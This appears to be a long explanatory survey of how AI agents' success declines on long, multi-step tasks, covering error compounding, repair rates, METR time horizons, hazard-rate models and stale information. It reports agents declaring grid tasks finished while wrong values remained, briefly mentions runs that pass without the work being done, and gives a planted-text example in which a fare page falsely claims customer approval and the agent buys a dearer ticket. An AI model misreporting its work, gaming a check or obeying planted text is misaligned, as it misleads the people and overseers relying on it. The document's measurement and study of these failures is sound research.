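In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared current models on real software. They built 105 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, each divided into three to six segments that build on one another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, those rates became 47% and 16%. Small differences therefore still compound in late 2026, although an average over segments can't show whether agents fail more often on later ones.

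### Self-conditioning in tool-using agents

The models in the running-sum test received no tool feedback when a total was wrong. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in ALFWorld, the simulated household described earlier, which does provide feedback. They paused runs by Qwen3-8B and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages. The agent then continued from the same state, with the same number of actions left. In a control condition, they inserted neutral turns of the same length instead. The table gives the change in the success rate, in percentage points, for runs paused a quarter of the way and halfway through.

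| Turns inserted | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 and −4.3 | −0.9 and −2.3 | 3.8 and 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 and −6.0 | −3.8 and −3.0 | 1.9 and 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 and −8.8 | −5.6 and −5.9 | 2.6 and 2.9 |

The effect therefore also occurs in tool use, but it is modest. With three inserted turns, about two thirds of the loss came from the extra length alone. Simply comparing runs with and without errors greatly overstates the effect. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of its error-free runs and 8.2% of those with an error, but hard tasks produce both errors and failures, so most of that gap probably has another cause. GPT-5.1 showed an even wider gap, 80.5% against 33.3%. Wang and colleagues did not insert failures into its runs, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from self-conditioning.

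The same caution applies to an estimate by Sinha and colleagues, who read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in 20% of cases on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but an agent can do that because it is stuck on a hard task, even if the record of its mistakes doesn't make further mistakes more likely.

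Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested which part of a failure record leads a model to repeat its mistake. Six small models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters, chose among four actions. Before any attempt, the probability of choosing a particular wrong tool call was 0.06. After the log showed that call and its error message, the probability rose to 0.54. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained. The models were mostly copying text from the log rather than responding to the error message.

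Deleting the failed call and trying again made exact repetition more common, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Larger models seem less prone to such loops. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six larger models and found three or more identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of trials after a tool failed.

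### How often agents repair their errors

Agents repair many of their mistakes, which works against a rising error rate. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on the desktop tasks and 32.8% on the web tasks. The web tasks used a different model and different software, so the web itself may not explain the difference. Repairs typically took two or three steps, but the longest took 78. On tasks where all the desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

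Repairing only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those on which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those on which they repaired none. Harder tasks may explain part of this difference, but we would also expect it if a single unrepaired error is enough to make a run fail.

After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse a fix that has worked before. If so, a past mistake can make later steps safer when the log also shows how the agent corrected it. The wrong answers in Sinha and colleagues' rewritten histories came with no such corrections. The difference in repair rates could also arise because some errors, such as typing into the wrong field, are both easy to make and easy to fix.

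How well an agent corrects its errors depends heavily on the feedback it gets from its environment. *LH-Bench* (2026) recorded 590 errors in 96 runs in which agents turned visual designs into working web pages. The agents repaired 70.3% of them. They repaired 47 of 51 syntax, type and build errors, for which the software reports the problem and often its location. They repaired only one of six configuration errors, which gave vaguer signals, though six cases are too few to establish a rate.

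Kraishan tested this in 1,920 trials on 24 tasks, making a tool fail on purpose in most trials and leaving the rest undisturbed for comparison. When a tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%, they did so 58.8% of the time. The second figure overstates how well agents detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, in which hidden failures lowered recovery by 37% relative to explicit ones. For the booking agent, a wrong number of bags is a hidden failure.

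Kraishan's results also limit what one can conclude from thinking models' success in the running-sum test. In three pairs of related models, the reasoning versions noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered no more often. Resisting the influence of one's own past errors is evidently a different skill from spotting a tool's false answer. However, Kraishan counted an agent as noticing a problem only if it said so, and reasoning models may have noticed more than they reported. An instruction to check every tool result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models that received it.

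Wrong values had no clear effect on the final state of the environment, but an error can matter without affecting that state. For example, an agent can misquote a fare to a customer while the airline's database stays the same.

### Steps that fail every time

Trying again helps if errors are random. It doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake each time. Suppose a model gets a step wrong with probability $q$, always with the same wrong answer, and the software keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead. The right answer then wins with probability

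$$\frac{(1-q)^k}{(1-q)^k+q^k}.$$

If $q$ is 8% and the winner needs a lead of three votes, the right answer wins 99.93% of the time. A task of 255 such steps would succeed 85% of the time with voting and almost never without it. But if $q$ is 55%, the right answer wins only 35% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With a required lead of ten votes, the right answer wins only 12% of the time.

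Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the winning strategy for two puzzles and asked for each move in a separate call that showed only the current position. This removed self-conditioning, since the models never saw their past errors, but it also prevented them from repairing those errors. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the models move a stack of discs between pegs, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini stayed at or below 8% on every move, for stacks of up to 12 discs. In Checkers Jumping, where they swap two rows of pieces along a line, most moves had error rates near zero, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time.

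The results for GPT-5.2 on Checkers Jumping show what those few moves do to a run. Voting continued until one answer led by three.

| Pieces per side | Moves needed | Success without voting | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 pieces per side but never solved the shorter one with 15, so length cannot explain the difference. A single move that the model usually gets wrong can explain it, but an average success rate per step would hide that move.

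LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, first samples the model's next move several times. If all the answers match, it accepts that move. If they differ, it has the model write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. A bad move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a reason to revise it. LEAD discards any sequence that conflicts with moves already made, then takes a vote among the rest. Because it looks ahead only when the first answers differ, it would not catch an error that the model makes every time.

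Looking ahead also showed the reverse of self-conditioning. When GPT-5.2 got the first of the eight moves right, its accuracy on the later moves stayed high. The difficult moves were mostly different for each model, so a second model might catch some of the first one's mistakes. However, the puzzles gave the models no tools or feedback, while a working agent would often get an error message after a bad move.

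Systematic failure also seems common in real programming tasks. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, cites a coding agent that solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five fresh attempts. If attempts were independent and every task equally hard, the agent would have solved 86.7% within five attempts. An agent that could never solve half of the tasks, and had a 66% chance of solving each of the others on each attempt, would get about the same results as the one Yang cites.

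Yang also argues that leaving a failed attempt in the context raises the error rate per step sevenfold on the next attempt. The evidence is weak because it comes from one system, which solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three, and Yang chose the one free parameter to match that result. Retries could also have helped so little because the remaining tasks were hard, which appears to be why they help little even when the agent starts afresh.

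Changing the method can help when repetition has stopped working. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a model in its fast mode solved 60.0% of the remaining programming exercises on its second try but only 20.0% on its fourth. It then switched to its reasoning mode and solved 13 of the 28 exercises left.

### Lost and rewritten memory

Long runs eventually outgrow the context, so the software has to drop or summarise part of the log, which can improve performance. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of handling the log in eight simulated environments. Qwen3-8B scored an average of 54.4 with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six exchanges. Cutting the log back to one exchange whenever it reached twelve gave 68.9, and adding a summary of the deleted part gave 68.8. Most of the benefit of summarising therefore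 seems to come from deleting old exchanges.

Wan and colleagues attribute this to imitation. While writing a reply, the models gave disproportionate weight to the words at the same position in their own earlier replies, as if those were examples to follow. Unlike self-conditioning, this can happen even when the earlier replies contain no errors. An agent that has searched six times in a row may search a seventh time just to continue the pattern. But removing older exchanges can also hurt performance. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on ALFWorld with its full history and 52.5 with only the last six exchanges. Summaries can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* cites an analysis suggesting that agents with summaries from earlier versions of their tools relied on outdated information about which tools existed, even though they could have checked the current list.

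A more serious problem arises when the log does not match the environment. In the running-sum test, correcting the history removed the error because the test had no environment outside the history. But if the booking agent has charged for the wrong number of bags, deleting the mistake from its log leaves the charge in the airline's database.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continue the same 319 paused runs, in which an agent had saved a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. With a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the log as if the agent had saved the correct value lowered the share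 of correct entries from 50% to 44%, even though the log now showed that value. The note and the rewritten action also differ in position and apparent author, so the note's honesty about the mistake may not be the only reason for the contrast.

A second experiment, in simulated everyday apps, kept the messages the same and varied the database. When a change had not taken effect, a success message cut the completion rate to 28%, compared with 45% for a failure message. When the change had taken effect, the success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%. Pakhomov and colleagues had to create these mismatches in the apps, but in the grid task they occurred on their own. Agents declared 1,074 of the grid runs finished, and in 393 of them the grid still held a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as saved.

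## How success falls as tasks get longer

Steps are a convenient unit in an experiment, but someone deciding whether to give an agent a job rarely knows how many steps it will take. They are more likely to know how long a person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a Berkeley research non-profit that tests AI systems, measures task length in human working time. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve gives it a stated chance of success, usually 50%.

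METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. An agent then attempts the same task six times independently, generally with the same instructions and tools, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs that passed without the agent doing the work. By 2026 METR's suite had 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of them had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so an expert's figure is used instead.

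For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the length of a task, the chance of success is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ follows by solving for the length:

$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

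The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people timed had never seen the project before, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the code.

### The horizon in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their progress is becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

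The update added much longer tasks, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgement. Models did worse on the open-ended ones. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

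In earlier horizon estimates, the margins of error widened quickly near the top of the scale. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Two months later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because few tasks in the suite were that long and none exceeded 30 hours, which is less than a working week. The newest figure must therefore depend heavily on the added tasks, whose lengths Newsroom America describes as estimates.

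Such estimates can be far off. In an analysis from March 2026, METR found that 80% of individual human timings fell within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the longest recorded task lengths are likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but the analysis could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

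METR leaves failed human attempts out of its average, which probably creates an error in the opposite direction, because a task that defeats many people probably takes longer than the successful times suggest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate, so the speed of progress is better established than any one model's horizon. The estimated speed could still be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

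Horizons also vary by type of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and as of January 2026 none of its tasks involved a conversation with a person. A 16-hour horizon would therefore be little help in predicting how often an agent books the right flight.

Work inside AI companies may be harder than the benchmark too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation itself, but a gap in this direction is unsurprising because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while most jobs are messier.

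### The half-life and its revision

METR chose the logistic curve because it fits well, without a theory of why agents fail. In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that comes with one. Suppose every minute of human work in a task carries the same risk that the agent will fail. The hazard rate is then constant, and

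$$P(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

The success rate halves each time the task gets longer by $h$, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. This is the rule $p^n$ with minutes of human work in place of steps. Under this rule, an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work in a row only a quarter of the time.

Ord's model fitted the early data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that an 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model then measured, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. If his model was right, agents were probably poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

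People did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would halve their success rate every 1.5 hours, or eight times over 12 hours, so only 0.4% of attempts at 12-hour tasks would succeed. More than 20% did. (Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, not every 1.5 hours.) This may be because people are better at repairing their errors. The data also pool people of different abilities, and the most able would account for much of the success on long tasks.

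In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tested whether agents' hazard rates were really constant. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive, which adds a shape parameter $k$:

$$P(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

When $k$ is 1, this is Ord's curve. When $k$ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton's estimates of $k$ for agents clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved. At that value, each doubling of length lowers the hazard rate by about a quarter. For people, $k$ was about 0.37. On tasks eight times as long as the 50% horizon, a $k$ of 0.6 gives a success rate of 9%, and a $k$ of 0.37 gives 22%, which is in line with the human results at 12 hours.

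In February 2026, Ord concluded that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate, because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have refuted the half-life model, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the curve it extends.

Hamilton's result is a weaker challenge to METR, because METR's logistic, read as a survival curve, also has a falling hazard rate whenever $\beta$ is 1 or less. The logistic also fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord still leaned towards the Weibull because he judged it more plausible before seeing the data.

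### What the curves imply at 99%

An airline could not use an agent that gets half its bookings wrong, so it cares more about the horizon at a high success rate than the 50% horizon. The table assumes a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR trusted its earlier task suite to measure. The steepness of the logistic curve is chosen so that its 80% horizon matches that of the Weibull curve with shape 0.7.

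| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Failures per 1,000 ten-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 7 |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 4.5 hours | 8.7 minutes | 11 |
| Logistic, $\beta$ = 0.86 | 3.2 hours | 4.5 minutes | 20 |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | 3.2 hours | 2.3 minutes | 28 |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 44 |

On all five curves, the agent completes half of its 16-hour tasks. For bookings that take a clerk ten minutes, the predicted failures would range from 7 to 44 per thousand, if the horizon applied to bookings at all. The gap can be even wider when each curve is fitted separately. Ord reports that the 99% horizon from Hamilton's Weibull fit was one twentieth as long as the one from the logistic fit.

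METR's data can't settle the matter. METR tested the curves by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, while the Weibull and most of the other candidates performed about equally well. A 99% horizon depends on rare failures at tasks that agents nearly always complete, and the suite contains too few such tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range. Almost none of them could be faulty, because if 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 98% and every 99% horizon would be zero.

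Failures on very short tasks also distort estimates of longer horizons. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A logistic curve has to decline gradually to fit a few failures on very short tasks, and this moves its midpoint towards longer tasks. Without those failures, a steeper curve fitted better.

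The choice of curve also changes forecasts. If improvement stretches the whole curve, horizons at every success rate have the same doubling time, as METR has found for the 50% and 80% horizons. If that doubling time is 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about 22 months with a constant hazard, or about 31 months with a Weibull shape of 0.7.

### Length as a stand-in for difficulty

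METR's data record only whether each run passed, not when a failed run went wrong, so these curves can't show whether an agent's risk of failing drops as a single run goes on. The hazard rate comes from comparing different tasks, and an eight-hour task differs from a one-hour task in more than length.

Ord had already noticed that a mixture of tasks can make the hazard seem to fall during a run, even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Across the whole collection, the 50% horizon is about three hours. A single constant hazard with a three-hour half-life would predict success on 2.5% of 16-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 25%. It would also predict a 99% horizon of 2.6 minutes, but the mixture gives 1.6 minutes. The mixture therefore produces better results on long tasks and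 worse results on short ones than a single constant hazard would predict, as Hamilton found.

Hilton proposed a more direct alternative, in which length matters because it is a proxy for difficulty. On this view, an agent fails more often on longer tasks because they are more likely to include something it can't do, not because they give it more chances to make a mistake.

METR's repeated runs show that an agent's success depends heavily on the particular task, even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of those tasks had been a coin toss, all six runs at a task would have had the same result only 3% of the time. So most of the uncertainty in the 50% figure comes from not knowing which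 task the agent will receive. Once the task is fixed, the outcome is often close to certain, and trying again helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

The pattern holds across the 26 models in METR's public data. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If a task's length determined the agent's chance of success and the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

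Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how difficult each task was, using item-response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised tests. It infers the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together, from who answered what. In their model, an agent with ability $\alpha$ succeeds at a task of difficulty $\theta$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\beta\theta)}}.$$

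Longer tasks are harder on average, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. If difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of length, and tasks of equal length were equally hard, this would reduce to METR's curve.

Difficulty hardly rose with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The plateau is hard to reconcile with a constant risk of failure per minute, because a 30-minute task would then carry fifteen times the cumulative hazard of a two-minute one. A model that allowed for the plateau predicted left-out tasks better than the logistic curve on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried, though some of the differences were small compared with their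 margins of error.

The same analysis gives some support to METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability on a suitably rescaled axis, the points nearly matched METR's horizons. The chart may therefore be a good record of how capable models have become, even where its conversion of capability into hours is doubtful. Difficulty may not keep rising in the same way for tasks that take weeks or months.

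Some long tasks are short tasks repeated. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them out. It counts a task as long when the work is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another problem. If the booking agent serves twenty customers in turn, the rule $p^n$ applies as long as the bookings are independent, and a horizon fitted to debugging tasks would predict a different success rate. A falling hazard across tasks is also consistent with the evidence that an agent's own errors can make its later steps worse, because that effect occurs within a run.

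### Ten models at four lengths

METR's tasks are mostly about software. In *Beyond pass@1*, posted in April, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested whether success declines in the same way across three kinds of work. They wrote 396 tasks, split evenly among software engineering, web research and document processing. A quarter of the tasks would take a person up to five minutes, a quarter 5 to 30 minutes, a quarter 30 minutes to two hours, and a quarter longer. Ten models with openly available weights, from Llama 3.1 8B to Kimi K2.5, made 23,392 runs. Half of the runs used an ordinary agent loop, and the other half added a notepad where the agent could store observations.

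With the ordinary loop, the models' mean success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8% and then 50.5% as tasks got longer, but was 52.1% on the longest. The models differed widely. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 93.9% on the shortest tasks to 82.8% on the longest, and Mistral Nemo from 53.5% to 8.1%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored 34.3% and 54.5% on the longest tasks, a gap that would not have shown up in a test made only of short tasks, where they scored 75.8% and 74.7%.

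The type of work mattered as much as the length. Khanal and colleagues divided every task into three to six parts and gave credit for each one completed:

| Work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

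The score for software halved, while the score for documents barely changed. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of actions an agent needs. Document tasks that took a person 45 to 60 minutes could take an agent as few as 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. The models also had different weaknesses. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded at 68.2% of web research tasks and 12.1% of software tasks, while GLM-4.5 Air succeeded at 50.0% and 77.3%.

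Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. For Qwen3 30B, they assume that a task in the 30-to-120-minute group has about four times as many steps as a short one. Raising the short-task success rate to the fourth power gives 33%, but the model achieved 22.2%. The conclusion depends on that factor of four. If length is measured in human time instead, the longest tasks are at least 24 times as long as the shortest, and a constant error rate would take DeepSeek V3 from 92.9% to at most 17%. It scored 79.8%, so by this measure success falls far more slowly than a constant error rate would predict, as it did in Hamilton's analysis.

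They attribute the supposedly faster decline to positive correlation between errors. But for given step success rates, positive correlation makes an error-free run more likely. One of their observations fits the difficulty explanation better. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the agent had completed the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. The first part was meant to be the simplest, so the longer tasks seem to have been harder from the start, although their first parts may also have been longer.

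Khanal and colleagues divided the variance in success on tasks over 30 minutes by the variance on shorter ones. The ratio was between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four strongest models, and at most 1.26 for the other six. They interpret the higher ratios as evidence that results vary more from run to run on longer tasks, and as a sign of capability, since weak models consistently fail at long tasks. However, they define the variance across tasks, so a model that always solved some long tasks and never solved others would also have a high variance.

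The ratio also adds little to the success rates. When outcomes are nearly all or nothing, the variance is close to $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on the two shorter groups to 83.2% on the two longer ones. Those rates alone give a ratio of 2.4, close to the measured 2.6. For Qwen3 32B, the calculated and measured ratios are both 1.26. Strong models' success rates fell from near 100%, where variance is small, towards the middle, while the weakest models' rates started low and fell towards zero, where variance is also small.

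On tasks over 30 minutes, the notepad lowered the partial-credit scores of six models, by as much as 0.14 for Kimi K2.5, and made no clear difference to the other four. Writing notes used up steps, and the software inserted the growing notepad into every turn. Both mattered because Khanal and colleagues capped the number of steps and ended any run that had used 120,000 input tokens. Those limits would affect the longest tasks most, so part of the measured decline in success may come from agents that reached a limit before they made a fatal mistake.

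## When the environment changes on its own

In Yao and colleagues' airline test, only the agent's actions change the records, so a seat that is free at the fourth step is still free at the tenth unless the agent books it. At a real airline, other customers can buy seats while the agent is asking about bags, the search tool can time out, and the customer can remember a meeting on the day of the return flight. The agent causes none of these changes and may find out about them late or not at all. The table gives an example of each way they can mislead the booking agent.

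| Source | What the agent sees | What is true | The wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | A valid card on the account | The bank has blocked the card | It promises a booking that it can't pay for |
| Stale information | A seat that was free ten minutes ago | Another customer has bought it | It books a connection to that flight |
| Failing tool | A timeout after it sends the payment | The payment went through | It charges the card again |
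| Vague user | "The fifth" | The customer means 5 June | It books 5 May |
| Altered website | A date field that used to take the day first | The field now takes the month first | It enters 5/6 and books 6 May |
| Planted text | A fare page saying that the customer has approved a flexible fare | The customer has approved nothing | It buys the dearer ticket |

### Hidden state

The blocked card misleads the agent even if nothing happens during the run, because the agent could never see the bank's records. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on this kind of gap. The agent works for a phone company and can read and change the company's records. A simulated customer holds the phone and has 30 tools for reading or changing its settings, none of which the agent can use. If mobile data has stopped working because the phone is in aeroplane mode, the company's records may look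 normal. The agent has to ask the customer to check the phone, explain which setting to change, and find out whether that helped.

For comparison, Barres and colleagues also gave the agent the phone's tools and replaced the customer with a written summary of the problem. Success was 18% lower for GPT-4.1 and 25% lower for o4-mini when they had to work through the customer. Not all of that loss comes from hidden state, because the summary also included the criteria for success.

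GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the phone tasks in 2025. In Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, the best models now score 99.1%, or one failure in 114 tasks, and small models such as GLM-4.7-Flash score almost as high. The test is no longer useful for comparing good agents. It also covers only a narrow kind of hidden state. Every task combines faults from the same 15 groups, and the phone changes only when the customer or the agent acts.

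### Information that goes out of date

Suppose a free seat on a flight has a 2% chance of being sold in any given minute. If an agent saw that the seat was free ten minutes ago, the probability that it is still free is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. If a trip needs seats on three flights and the agent checked all three ten minutes ago, the probability that all three are still free is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. The plan is therefore wrong almost half the time, even though every query result was correct when the agent checked.

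Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, give a general version. If a fact changes at a constant rate $\lambda$, it still holds after time $\tau$ with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau}$. For the seat, $\lambda$ is about 0.0202 per minute. They divide the age of the information into the time between the last check and the decision, $\Delta_{\text{fresh}}$, and the time between the decision and the action, $\Delta_{\text{act}}$:

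$$\Pr[\text{the fact holds}]=e^{-\lambda\Delta_{\text{fresh}}}\,e^{-\lambda\Delta_{\text{act}}}.$$

Checking again before the decision improves only the first factor. If the customer then takes five minutes to find a card, a single seat is still free at most 90% of the time, and three seats are all still free at most 74% of the time. When a plan depends on several facts that change independently, the rates at which they change add together.

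Re-checking just before payment helps more, but it also takes time. Suppose the agent's three readings are ten minutes old and each new check takes a minute. If it pays at once, at least one seat is gone in 45% of runs. If it checks all three seats first and pays as soon as the last result arrives, it tries to pay for a missing seat in only 3% of runs. In another 52%, a check shows that a seat has gone, and the agent can look for a replacement before it spends any money. But seats keep selling during those three minutes, so all three are still available at payment in 45% of runs instead of 55%. Finding out before paying still matters because, although an airline would normally reject payment for a sold seat, an agent buying three separate tickets might already have paid for two of them.

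These figures apply when seats sell independently and at a steady rate. If sales come in bursts that affect all three flights together, the plan works more than 55% of the time, even with the same 82% chance that each seat is still available. Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that real facts often change in bursts.

How useful it is to recheck a fact depends on how fast the fact changes. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), people judged whether an assistant should reuse an earlier result or fetch a new one. Their instructions contrasted stock prices, which can go stale within seconds, with the list of United Nations members, which an assistant might check once a year. According to Merimi and colleagues, agents misjudge when enough time has passed to need a new query. Agents can also check far too often. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports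 two runs in which an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B queried the same source several hundred times within one step.

The alternative is to have news sent to the agent after it has decided. Merimi and colleagues tested this with invented decisions and news. In one example, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces works at a substation that supplies the restaurant's district. They write the share of decisions that end up right as

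$$A=(1-\pi)K+\pi\big[\rho S+(1-\rho)L\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of decisions that should change, and $K$ is the probability that the model keeps a decision that should stand. Decisive news reaches the model with probability $\rho$. The model switches with probability $S$ if that news arrives and $L$ if it doesn't. Without updates, $\rho$ and $L$ are zero and $K$ is one, so accuracy is $1-\pi$. In one set of 75 decisions, this was 36%. That result follows from the design of the test, because the original choice was always right when the model made it.

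Sending each news item to the three decisions whose text matched it best raised accuracy to 98.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 97.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85.3% for Qwen3-235B. Sending every item to every open decision used about four times as many tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol then got every decision right, but Qwen3-235B fell to 78.7% because it abandoned good plans in response to irrelevant news. In a second set of tests, the models received only news that was related to their plans but gave no reason to change them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of its plans, Qwen3-235B kept 41%, and the small model Ministral 8B kept 19%. Both weaker models abandoned every plan where the disruption would end before the activity began.

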